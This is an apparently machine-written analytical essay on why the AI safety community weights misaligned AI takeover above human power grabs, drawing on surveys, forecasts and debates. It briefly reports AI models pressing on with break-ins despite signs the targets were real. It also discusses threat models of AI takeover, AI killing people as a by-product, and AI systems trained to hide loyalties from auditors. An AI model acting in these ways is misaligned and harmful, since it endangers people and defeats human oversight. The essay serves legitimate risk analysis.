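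When hardly anyone worked on alignment, that neglect was a reason to give takeover a higher probability. Preventing takeover now gets far more direct effort than preventing power grabs, so the same reasoning should lower takeover's share of the probability. It is hard to check whether estimates have changed as a result, because AI systems became much more capable while the field was growing.

*Loss of alignment is not the high order bit for AI risk* makes a strong version of this argument. It starts from a 15% risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI if people first solve the problem of humans abusing weaker systems. But most safety investment goes to alignment, so they may not solve it. Abuse could then cause a catastrophe first, or be so hard to deal with that AI research slows down or stops. If people do solve it, that work may also make alignment easier. The post argues that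 the unconditional risk from misalignment could therefore be "well below 5%".

The argument is right that these effects lower the risk, but it is doubtful that they lower it from 15% to below 5%. Together they would have to remove more than two thirds of the risk. For that to happen, human abuse would have to end or stall AI development very often, or solutions to human abuse would have to help a great deal with alignment.

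### What insiders have said

Several people in the field have said that neglectedness influences what they work on or recommend. Very few of these statements are about probability, and none of the people below says that a shortage of researchers raised their own estimate of how likely takeover is.

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, comes closest to saying that the field focuses too much on misalignment. His *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (May 2024) summarises more than 25 private conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers. He wrote that "it seems plausible the community is somewhat too focused on risks from misalignment" compared with misuse or concentration of power.

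This sentence comes from a list of neglected gaps, so it is about how much effort they receive. Todd doesn't say that anyone overestimated the probability of takeover. He also hedged the claim and couldn't name the people he had talked to, so outsiders can't tell how many of them agreed. He did think some problems that would remain with aligned AI could be very important if alignment had a significant chance of being solved. But most of these problems couldn't yet absorb many people.

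In 2016 Karnofsky explained how his organisation chose among risks: "we prefer to work on risks receiving less attention from others". Garfinkel gave a similar reason in 2018 for continuing to support AI safety despite his doubts about the arguments. Both men were explaining why they chose certain work, and both openly acknowledged that the risk might turn out to be small.

The February 2026 survey of leading figures also asked which risks should get more resources. One respondent thought all of them deserved much more support, and explained that "my answers here focus primarily on which ones seem most neglected". That was a sensible way to answer a question about additional resources, but it would be a mistake to read the resulting ranking as a list of the most likely catastrophes.

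Specialists sometimes misread each other in this way. One researcher said that alignment wasn't the most valuable thing "on the margin", and later complained that alignment researchers seemed to hear that nobody should work on it. Someone replied that the original wording had been pretty close to that.

*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he said so, people asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the remaining 1%. The post argues that 1% of something huge is still huge, but that people ought to notice when their top priority has become "arguably 100x less important".

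By the formula, they should, because if *p* falls to a hundredth of its old value and nothing else changes, so does the value of another worker. Other problems may well then take priority. This is a second-hand story about one person, but it shows how people can keep a priority after the probability that justified it has fallen. It doesn't show neglectedness distorting a probability, since the researcher had changed his estimate and only his friends' advice stayed the same.

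The critic who complained about low public numbers suggested that people give only a lower bound on the probability because it is "sufficient for the set of actions we're currently trying to justify". If so, priorities were affecting which probabilities people published. But he was describing other people's motives, and the effect he described made AI risk look smaller.

In 2016, Karnofsky saw a risk that an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists had distorted his organisation's view of how important AI was, although he wasn't discussing neglectedness. His team asked to talk to 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had talked to 25 by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. That was only mildly reassuring, because most of the researchers hadn't spent much time on the question, and a few prominent people who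 might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

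## Whether takeover gets more weight because it is thought worse

Someone who thinks a misaligned takeover and a human power grab are equally likely can still have a good reason to work on takeover if she thinks it would do more damage. Longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of actions on the far future, have a specific argument for thinking so. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, argues that an astronomical number of people could live in the future and that what happens matters equally whenever it happens. On that view, a catastrophe that ends humanity is far worse than one that kills nearly as many people but lets civilisation recover.

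### The argument from extinction

Most of what people do now has no predictable effect on the far future. Governments repeal laws, dictators die, and new technologies shift the balance of power. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a strong intuition that the effects of our actions "wash out", often within years. Extinction looks like the exception because it is permanent.

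Many longtermists also think misaligned AI is by far the most likely cause of extinction. Some people would probably survive even a disaster that killed the vast majority, but an AI system might deliberately kill the survivors too if humans were an obstacle to its goals. A dictator usually has a reason to keep other people alive, because they are useful for his or her goals.

Two equally likely outcomes can differ greatly in expected loss if one is thought worse. Suppose that takeover and a power grab each have a 5% chance of happening, and that half of all takeovers kill everyone but only one power grab in a hundred does. For someone who counts only extinction, the expected loss from takeover is then 50 times as large.

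One reply to Hutchinson argues that preventing extinction has special long-run importance only if the risk is high now and very low later, because saving humanity this decade achieves little if something else kills everyone in the next. People who expect the risk to fall this way usually think space settlement will lower it, since a single disaster could no longer reach everyone. But settlers would take their ideas and social structures with them, and a dictatorship spread over many star systems might be as hard to end as humanity would be to wipe out.

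### Who guides the future

MacAskill thinks AI takeover has little to do with whether civilisation survives. In a May 2026 reply to Hutchinson, he put the chance that humans still exist after 2100 if AI disempowers them at above 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He wrote that in essentially all of these cases AI still spreads to the stars. He therefore sees AI safety as a question of who guides the future.

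He had already explained the implications of this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A longtermist might believe that nobody can predictably improve a future with a civilisation in it, and that only an empty future is reliably worse. A takeover would probably lead to a growing civilisation of AI systems, so on this view she has no grounds for calling it bad in the long run. If she does call it bad, she is judging one civilisation against another, and she can hardly refuse to do the same for a world under a dictator.

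Even if humans went extinct, their part of the universe might not stay empty. MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived, and about 50% likely that aliens would settle the area if no species on Earth did. If both chances are 50%, the area has a 25% chance of staying empty. If the replacements would be about as good as a human civilisation, preventing extinction is then worth about 75% less than the simple argument implies.

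He also doubts that a dictator's influence would fade. A ruler with advanced AI could train a system to enforce a constitution, store copies in many places, and reload the original to check whether later versions had changed their goals. The ruler might also extend his life indefinitely, upload his mind, or design the next generation to approve of him, which would leave little need for surveillance. Hutchinson takes these possibilities seriously but remains unsure, because new technology has often unseated the powerful and advanced AI would produce a lot of it.

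All this removes much of extinction's special status, but rule by misaligned AI could still be much worse than rule by a person. Matthew Barnett, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the general preference for human values over AI values as largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He says he vehemently disagrees with many humans and still respects their autonomy. His argument is a fair objection to assuming that values are worse just because an AI holds them, but it is less reassuring about an AI that has seized power by force, since that AI hasn't respected anyone else's autonomy.

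### How many people would die

Someone who doesn't care about the far future could still think takeover is worse because it would kill more people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects around 50% of people now living to die if misaligned AI takes over, and in that case he puts the chance of human extinction at around 25%. The 50% is an average over outcomes that range from almost no deaths to everyone dying.

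He considers three causes:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die (including extinction) |
| AI that actively wants to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average |

Industrial expansion could kill people as a by-product, for instance if AI systems boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to keep humans alive might be enough. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AI systems would have such a wish, and a 20% chance that it would fail to protect people anyway, perhaps because competing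 systems couldn't risk the delay. That leaves about a 70% chance that a slight wish exists and is enough, which he adjusts upwards because AI systems might care a good deal more.

Critics in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI that cared slightly about humans wouldn't necessarily give them a small share of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly preferred a world with humans might always find something it wanted more, especially if a billionth of its resources was a whole galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to make small sacrifices, which people also have. He thought even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

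Other critics thought an AI only slightly stronger than humanity would kill people to prevent a counter-attack. Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35%.

He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. He also thinks that moving the chance of extinction from 10% to 90% shouldn't change most people's actions much, because the survivors would have lost control of the future either way. But for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, an expected death toll of half the population is a strong reason to rank takeover above a coup. Past dictators killed millions but never came close to that. This comparison may understate how many people a future dictator would kill, since past dictators needed people to work and fight for them, and one with an AI workforce might not.

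### Davidson's comparison of the two rulers

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Davidson compares human and AI rulers and leans towards the view in the title.

Davidson first compares AI systems with people on average. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers reward AI systems for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can monitor them much more closely than society monitors people. Davidson finds today's models nicer and more patient than most humans, and he expects future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

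But the people and AI systems that seize power aren't typical. Suppose that four possible humans have moral scores of 4, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, four possible AI systems score 1, 7, 8 and 8, and any that score 4 or less seize power. The AI systems average 6 and the humans 5, but the AI that seizes power scores 1 and the human who does scores 4. Davidson thinks something like this could happen because we know much less about the values of future AI systems than about those of people, so the possible values of AI systems are more spread out.

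He then partly takes this back. Whether an AI seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it accepts correction and respects the law. A takeover would show that training had failed to teach this restraint, but it would be weaker evidence that training had failed to teach kindness, so an AI might take over to pursue fairly good goals. He also doubts that AI systems will want anything truly alien, since they seem to pick up the same broad concepts people use. One reader objected that systems trained by trial and error often learn goals their trainers never intended, and saw no reason these should make sense to humans.

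Human takeover could also select strongly for bad character. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and Davidson expects those who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed. They may also be sadistic or want revenge, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. But a ruler who already has everything has less to gain from mistreating people.

Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. He argues that an AI able to seize the world would have to be extremely smart, so it should avoid extremely damaging mistakes, such as mishandling threats from other powers. This argument seems weaker than he suggests, because he accepts that a human who followed AI advice could do just as well.

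His main doubt about his own case is about how future AIs will be trained. Developers are running out of internet text, and future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks in programming or research. These tasks reward habits such as making progress every minute and avoiding anything the task doesn't need. An AI with those drives might use the future for something that has almost no value to people. In the break-ins of 2026, Claude models pushed on with an exercise despite signs that the targets were real. That looks more like the behavior he worries about than the kindness and patience he describes in his opening argument.

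One reader thought the arguments supported the opposite conclusion, though with significant uncertainty. The same reader recalled that various people on LessWrong had considered the question and decided that human takeover was probably better in expectation. So at least some people in the community had reasons for thinking AI takeover was worse.

### Whether one takeover forestalls the other

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson called the risk of coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". He thought coups would deserve attention even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. One reader replied that, if so, a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen to humanity. Suppose human takeover loses 10% of the future's value and AI takeover loses all of it. If the human ruler ends the race that was making AI takeover likely, humanity loses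 10% for certain instead of risking everything, which is an improvement if AI takeover was more than 10% likely.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a human takeover removes the whole risk of AI takeover. If a probability *r* remains afterwards, then

expected loss after a human takeover = *r* × 100% + (1 − *r*) × 10%.

With some made-up risks, the reply holds in the first two of these cases and fails in the other two:

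| Effect of the human takeover | AI takeover risk without it | AI takeover risk after it | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the risk | 30% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Halves the risk | 30% | 15% | 30% | 23.5% |
| Raises the risk | 30% | 40% | 30% | 46% |
| Ends a risk that was already small | 5% | 0% | 5% | 10% |

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives some support to the first case. A person can use AI to rule the world only if it reliably does what he wants, so an AI obedient enough to install a dictator is less likely to overthrow him.

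The same point supports the last case. Lukas Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors, agreed that AI takeover would be much less likely after a successful coup, partly because the AI systems had just handed power to a person when they could have kept it. But handing it over would suggest that alignment had been going well and AI takeover had been unlikely anyway. He therefore thought coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over.

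The risk might also go up. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that plotters would have to do dangerous things, such as training AI systems to hide their loyalties and fool auditors, or following plans they didn't fully understand. A coup in one country might not end the race with other countries. And a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler as a front until it no longer needed one, in which case the apparent human takeover would not have prevented an AI takeover.

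The reply therefore works best if AI takeover was likely before the coup and very unlikely after it. It is hard for both to be true, because AI obedient enough to make takeover very unlikely after the coup would usually have made it unlikely before the coup too.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. If so, the value of alignment research also depends on how bad AI takeover is compared with human takeover. Suppose that alignment research prevents an AI takeover by giving one person control of the AI, and that half the people in that position would seize power. If human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, the research keeps 95% of the value it would have if nobody seized power. If the two are equally bad, it keeps half, and if human takeover is twice as bad, its net value is zero.

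### How much extra effort severity can justify

By the formula for marginal effort, a risk that is twice as bad deserves twice as much effort, all else equal. If half of the misuse answers in the 2020 survey were about power grabs, the average respondent thought takeover was about four times as likely as a power grab. MacAskill guessed that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much effort as power concentration. If takeover is four times as likely, it would also have to be 2.5 to 25 times as bad as a power grab to justify those ratios.

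If takeover is ten times as bad, as Davidson supposed for the sake of argument, the right ratio of effort is 40 to 1, well inside MacAskill's range. So a fairly ordinary view about severity could explain the whole gap between effort and probability. But if Davidson's own leaning is correct, the ratio should be below 4 to 1. The case for the present imbalance therefore depends on a judgement about the values of future rulers, and there is little evidence for that judgement.

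How bad a takeover would be affects the expected loss from it but not its probability, so someone who says that takeover is most of the risk needs to say which of the two she means.

However, severity can affect takeover's share of the probability through the definition of a catastrophe. Suppose takeovers and power grabs are each 10% likely, but every takeover is permanent and only one power grab in five is. If only permanent disasters count as existential catastrophes, takeover's share rises from 50% to 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. A survey about existential catastrophe could therefore give takeover a much larger share than a survey about who is likely to seize power, even if the same people answered both.

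## Who becomes a safety researcher, and what they are able to work on

A machine-learning researcher who worries about AI may end up in alignment because it is the part of the problem she knows how to work on. Her choice then reflects her training and isn't evidence of how likely she thinks takeover is. But the field's estimates of that likelihood could also depend on who joins and how their views change afterwards.

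### Skills and comparative advantage

A person has a comparative advantage in the work at which she gives up least by doing it instead of something else. Suppose everyone in a community thinks a human power grab is twice as likely as a misaligned takeover and equally bad, and so values the same amount of progress against power grabs twice as highly. A year of work might then be worth this much:

| | Progress on alignment | Progress on power grabs | Value of alignment work | Value of power-grab work |
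|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | 10 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Political scientist | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The machine-learning researcher still does more good by working on alignment. If the community consists of 90 people like her and 10 political scientists, 90% of its effort goes to the danger that all 100 members consider less likely. She should switch only once so many people work on alignment that the value of another year of work on it has fallen by more than 60%.

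Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, described them in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). He separated misalignment from what he called strategic risks, which come from how governments and companies react to advanced AI. A government or company might start an arms race, attack a rival early, or use a strong lead in AI against most people's interests. Dewey discussed these risks first because effective altruists had historically emphasised them less.

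Dewey wanted to fund people who could work out what powerful actors should do in different scenarios. They would need to know about geopolitics, global governance and the history of technology policy, and understand machine learning well enough to follow developers' forecasts. He couldn't find an academic field that already had such people, and admitted that "we're not really sure how to build this field". Open Philanthropy funded the Future of Humanity Institute, talked to think tanks and government groups, and made a few experimental grants to see who would do useful work.

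Machine-learning departments already had people with the right skills for alignment research, and a grant to one professor could pay for several students. Open Philanthropy made large grants to Stuart Russell's group in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal, and planned a fellowship for doctoral students. It also held a workshop where academics gave talks about alignment. Dewey thought they took to the problem quickly, and he had found it easier than expected to interest AI researchers.

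None of these reasons depends on takeover being more likely than a human power grab, and Dewey gave no probability for either. He was also very unsure how hard alignment would be. Some of the people he consulted thought developers would solve it anyway while making AI useful, while others thought nobody knew where to begin. He thought building the field was worthwhile under either view. His reasons are good evidence that the supply of skills affected where the money went, though they come from a single funder.

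Researchers' skills explain the field's growth better than they explain its beginnings. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had a laboratory career that pushed him towards alignment, and Bostrom could have written a book about dictators with obedient superintelligent AI. People also choose which skills to learn. The newcomers Garfinkel recalled asking whether a doctorate in machine learning would take too long wanted the training because they were already worried about AI.

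Once funders have paid for training in alignment, though, the imbalance can sustain itself. Professors supervise students who later supervise their own, and each generation finds alignment easier to enter than a field with few supervisors or jobs. A funder who wanted more work on power grabs in 2017 would first have had to create much of the supervision and jobs that field lacked.

Alignment researchers seem to have the same preference for workable problems. On LessWrong, they have debated why interpretability is so popular. One said that it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, and compared the field to someone searching for lost keys under a streetlight. Another pointed out that it also trains people for ordinary machine-learning jobs. Either reason could attract researchers who don't think interpretability addresses the most probable danger.

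### How joining can filter beliefs

A group can have a much higher average estimate than the people it recruits from, even if nobody changes their mind. Take 1,000 people who are qualified to do safety research and suppose that the more worried they are, the more likely they are to join:

| Probability of takeover | Qualified people | Fraction who join | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 0% | 0 |
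| 10% | 250 | 4% | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| **Average probability** | **5.7%** | | **36.7%** |

The 30 who join give takeover an average probability of about 37%, more than six times the average for all 1,000. Their median is 50%, compared with 1% for the full group. Even if all 30 answered a survey honestly, the results would be a very poor guide to what qualified people think.

The joining rates are invented, but it makes sense that people more worried about takeover would join at higher rates. A rough calculation from 2023 compared a graduate stipend of $35,000 a year with an entry-level software salary of $123,000, a difference of $440,000 over five years. Someone who puts the probability of takeover at 50% might give up that much, but someone who puts it at 1% would need another reason, such as enjoying the work. This selection effect should be weaker for safety jobs at AI companies,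 where people give up much less money.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an audience at Harvard. Before the event, attendees put the probability of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among machine-learning researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The audience had only chosen to attend a public event, a much smaller commitment than a career. The comparison is imperfect because the organisers changed the question's wording slightly and AI advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys.

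Who joins the field can affect the average share of total AI risk that its members assign to takeover, as well as the absolute probability they give it. Imagine 100 people who all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%. Half of them assign 40 percentage points to takeover and 10 to human power grabs, and the other half do the reverse, so takeover's average share is 50%. If most jobs are in alignment, perhaps 20 of the first half join but only 5 of the second. Takeover's average share among members is then 68%, although they are no more worried about AI overall than the people who stayed out.

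The skills a field hires for and the beliefs of its members can reinforce each other. A field that hires mainly for technical work will lose some people whose main fear is political, and a later survey of its members will understate how common that fear is.

### After people join

Colleagues and attachment to her own work may both change what a new member believes. Attachment should make researchers slow to lower their estimates, since deciding that takeover is unlikely means admitting that they may have spent years on the wrong problem. Yet most respondents in the 2020 survey had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since joining the field. This is evidence against the idea that members only become more alarmed, but it isn't decisive, because that scenario is only one kind of takeover and people who lost most of their worry may have left before the survey.

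The best evidence on how colleagues influence researchers comes from a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger which events before 2030 would most change their minds. For both groups, one of the most informative events was whether their own peers changed their minds. The institute thought this was more likely to reflect trust in peers' judgement than conformity, since if people you trust become much less worried, they have probably learned something. A researcher could sensibly defer to her colleagues for this reason, but if they all defer to each other, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had each reached the same view independently.

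### Comparisons with machine-learning researchers

Researchers outside the safety community have long given lower estimates of existential risk from AI than people who specialise in speculative questions about it. Astral Codex Ten summarises a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in philosophy of AI and similar fields put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at about 7%.

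The largest later surveys of this kind come from AI Impacts. In 2023 its team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 replied. Respondents saw different versions of the question about the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for most versions and 10% for one.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in 2025, gives good reasons to think that the 5% median didn't result from worried people being keener to reply. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was still 5% among those who had thought about the subject little or very little.

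Safety researchers give much higher probabilities. The median in the February 2026 survey of leading figures was 25%, although that covered every cause, not only AI. Two earlier surveys asked more specifically about misalignment. In 2021, 91% of researchers on long-term AI topics at organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what people intended. In 2022, about half of researchers who had published on machine learning gave at least a 10% chance that humans would fail to control AI and die out or permanently lose power as a result. The questions aren't identical, but the difference is what we would expect if people who are more worried about AI are more likely to become safety researchers.

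The 2022 answers also hint at how much of the risk machine-learning authors attribute to takeover. Almost the same fraction of them, 48%, gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes in general. If they consider loss of control about as probable as extremely bad outcomes of any kind, they seem to regard it as a large part of the risk. But AI Impacts has found that its respondents' answers depend on wording, and naming a particular danger can make people take it more seriously. A similar question about human power grabs might also have received a high number.

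Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. His complaint is partly right even if the totals are informative, because readers can't learn from them which route to extinction respondents had in mind.

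A University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers came closer to measuring relative concern. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11% were most worried about malicious use and another 10% about misuse.

This suggests that researchers outside the safety community divide their worry very differently from those inside it. It is weak evidence of how they divide the probability of catastrophe, because a person can put extinction at 5% and worry more about fraud happening now. The survey's sample may also be less representative than the one collected by AI Impacts, which reports that only 4% of the people invited took part, compared with 15% for its own survey. AI Impacts is a competitor, but the difference in response rates matters and is easy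 to check.

### Comparisons with forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with *superforecasters*, generalists who have a strong record of predicting events over months or a few years. In its 2022 tournament, 169 people from the two groups forecast dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. With seven answers of exactly zero excluded, the middle 90% of estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that AI experts thought extinction from AI much more likely than superforecasters did, and that neither group persuaded the other much.

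Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments, and couldn't absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute's 2023 project tested this with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

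The sceptics and the concerned group barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to growing attention to AI among policymakers and the public, rather than to the discussions. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

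The institute found deeper differences in how the two groups reason. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics were better at meeting deadlines, so they may be more conscientious, and some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. If temperament affects who is persuaded that AI takeover is a serious risk, it can also affect who joins the field.

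But the study counted only catastrophes in which humanity goes extinct, or its population or economy collapses to a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of deaths from takeover appeared earlier, replied that only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover would meet this definition. A bloodless coup wouldn't count. We therefore can't tell from the figures how either group would divide the risk between takeover and human power grabs.

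When the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including ones caused by misuse, the median estimates were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. The two groups disagree largely about speed and about how hard it is to kill everyone.

#### Who selected the sceptics?

One superforecaster argued in the comments that the result should trouble safety researchers, because careful people with little at stake had spent many hours on the arguments and rejected them. The superforecaster added that safety researchers have a motive to believe the arguments, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

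One of the study's participants replied that the institute had picked the sceptics because they gave low estimates. Failing to persuade people chosen for disagreeing with you is much weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters chosen at random. The superforecaster answered that the earlier tournament had used a broader group, whose estimates hadn't changed much either. That partly answers the objection, but the broader group had less time with the arguments, so neither study shows whether many hours of discussion would change typical superforecasters' estimates.

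The concerned group wasn't a random sample either. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended its members. The gap between 20% and 0.12% therefore partly reflects how the institute designed the study, and we shouldn't read it as the difference between experts and forecasters in general.

#### Whose forecasts came true?

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the superforecasters had done worse than the experts on AI. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while experts had given 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given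 8.6%.

This should reduce confidence that AI will change the world slowly. It doesn't show that the experts are right about catastrophe, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and people with better short-run forecasts didn't give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-run risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed a new panel, in May and June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Both figures again cover every route to such a catastrophe. If progress is rapid, the median expert also saw roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. These experts clearly don't regard political breakdown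 as a remote possibility, but their forecast isn't an estimate for human power grabs, because a democracy could become authoritarian without any permanent seizure of power.

### An estimate for each danger

To learn whether membership affects takeover's share, we need people outside the safety community to estimate several dangers separately. The nearest thing is a study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 AI experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and questioned them in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years:

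| Risk | If nobody adds safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

These experts thought power centralisation was about as likely as misalignment to cause a catastrophe. They also expected practical safeguards to reduce the risk from misalignment slightly more than the risk from power centralisation.

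However, the categories don't match takeover and power grabs. Power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and dangerous capabilities could cause harm through misaligned systems as well as malicious people. The threshold for a catastrophe was also far lower than in the forecasting studies. A financial loss of more than $100 billion could qualify, so humanity might recover from most of these catastrophes.

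Selection could affect each row separately, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Between 34 and 163 of them rated each one. People who study political power may have rated power centralisation, while alignment researchers may have rated misalignment, and each group had a reason to think its own subject dangerous. But worry about power centralisation was not confined to its specialists. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, 23.5% chose it, making it the second most common choice after weapons and cyberattacks.

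These results resemble those of the 2020 survey of the safety community, which also found no large gap between the risk from misaligned takeover and the risk from deliberate human action. The evidence is rather thin, but it suggests that safety researchers differ from other experts more in how much danger they see than in how they divide it between the two routes. If that is right, skills and funding explain the field's lopsided effort better than a distorted view of which route is more likely.

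### Expertise or selection?

Safety researchers may also give high estimates because they understand the subject better. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned. A safety researcher can reasonably argue from this that people become worried once they understand the problem.

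But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. Similarly, most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, but this gives an atheist little reason to change their mind, because believers have more reason to enter the field. We would see the same majority if studying the arguments had convinced them.

Selection also affects the people safety researchers are compared with. If AI companies recruit from the same 1,000 qualified people to build more capable systems, perhaps 40% of those who put takeover at 1% would accept, along with 20% of those at 10% and 4% of those at 50%, since few people want to build something they think may destroy them. The companies would get 332 people with an average estimate of about 2.7%. An outsider comparing the two groups would find that the 30 safety researchers' average estimate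 is about fourteen times higher, even though both groups came from the same pool, whose average was 5.7%. Neither group's average is a good estimate of what the whole pool believes, and company staff have a financial reason to keep their estimates low.

If expertise explains the worry, people's estimates should rise as they study the subject, whereas selection requires only that those who join were worried from the start. The sceptics in the 2023 project hardly changed their estimates after a median of 80 hours, and machine-learning researchers who had barely thought about the question gave the same median estimate as all respondents. Both results fit selection somewhat better, but the institute chose its sceptics for their doubts, and "having thought about" the effects of smart machines isn't the same as knowing the arguments about alignment. A stronger test would be to ask students for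 their estimates before they met those arguments and again several years later, including those who had chosen other work.

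## The turn towards human power grabs as a test

Since 2023 the safety community has paid much more attention to the danger that people will use AI to seize power. This shift lets us test the explanations for the community's emphasis on misaligned takeover, because they predict different reactions when another risk becomes prominent.

If path dependence explains the emphasis on misaligned takeover, we would expect researchers to neglect human power grabs or treat them as a form of misaligned takeover. If neglectedness explains it, researchers should move towards power grabs because so few people work on them, without changing their estimates of how likely each risk is. If probability explains it, researchers should revise those estimates when they get relevant evidence, and then shift their effort to match.

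Explanations based on skills and severity give weaker predictions. If skills explain the focus on misaligned takeover, we would expect machine-learning researchers to take up the parts of human power grabs that need machine learning and leave the politics to others. If people put misaligned takeover first because they think it worse, we would expect them to move only if they change their minds about how bad AI and human rulers would be.

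The test has a large gap because we have no good record of how likely the field thought power grabs were before the shift began. Even the 2020 survey had no separate option for them. We have to use the timing of the shift, and the reasons people gave for it, to judge whether their probability estimates changed.

### From the OpenAI board to the coup report

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Dismissal was the strongest check the board had on him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back with a mostly new board.

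In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, and losses in one area speed up losses in another. A company that no longer needs workers, for example, can lobby a government that no longer needs their taxes. The argument shares much with Part 1 of Christiano's 2019 essay, so it partly continued earlier thinking in the field.

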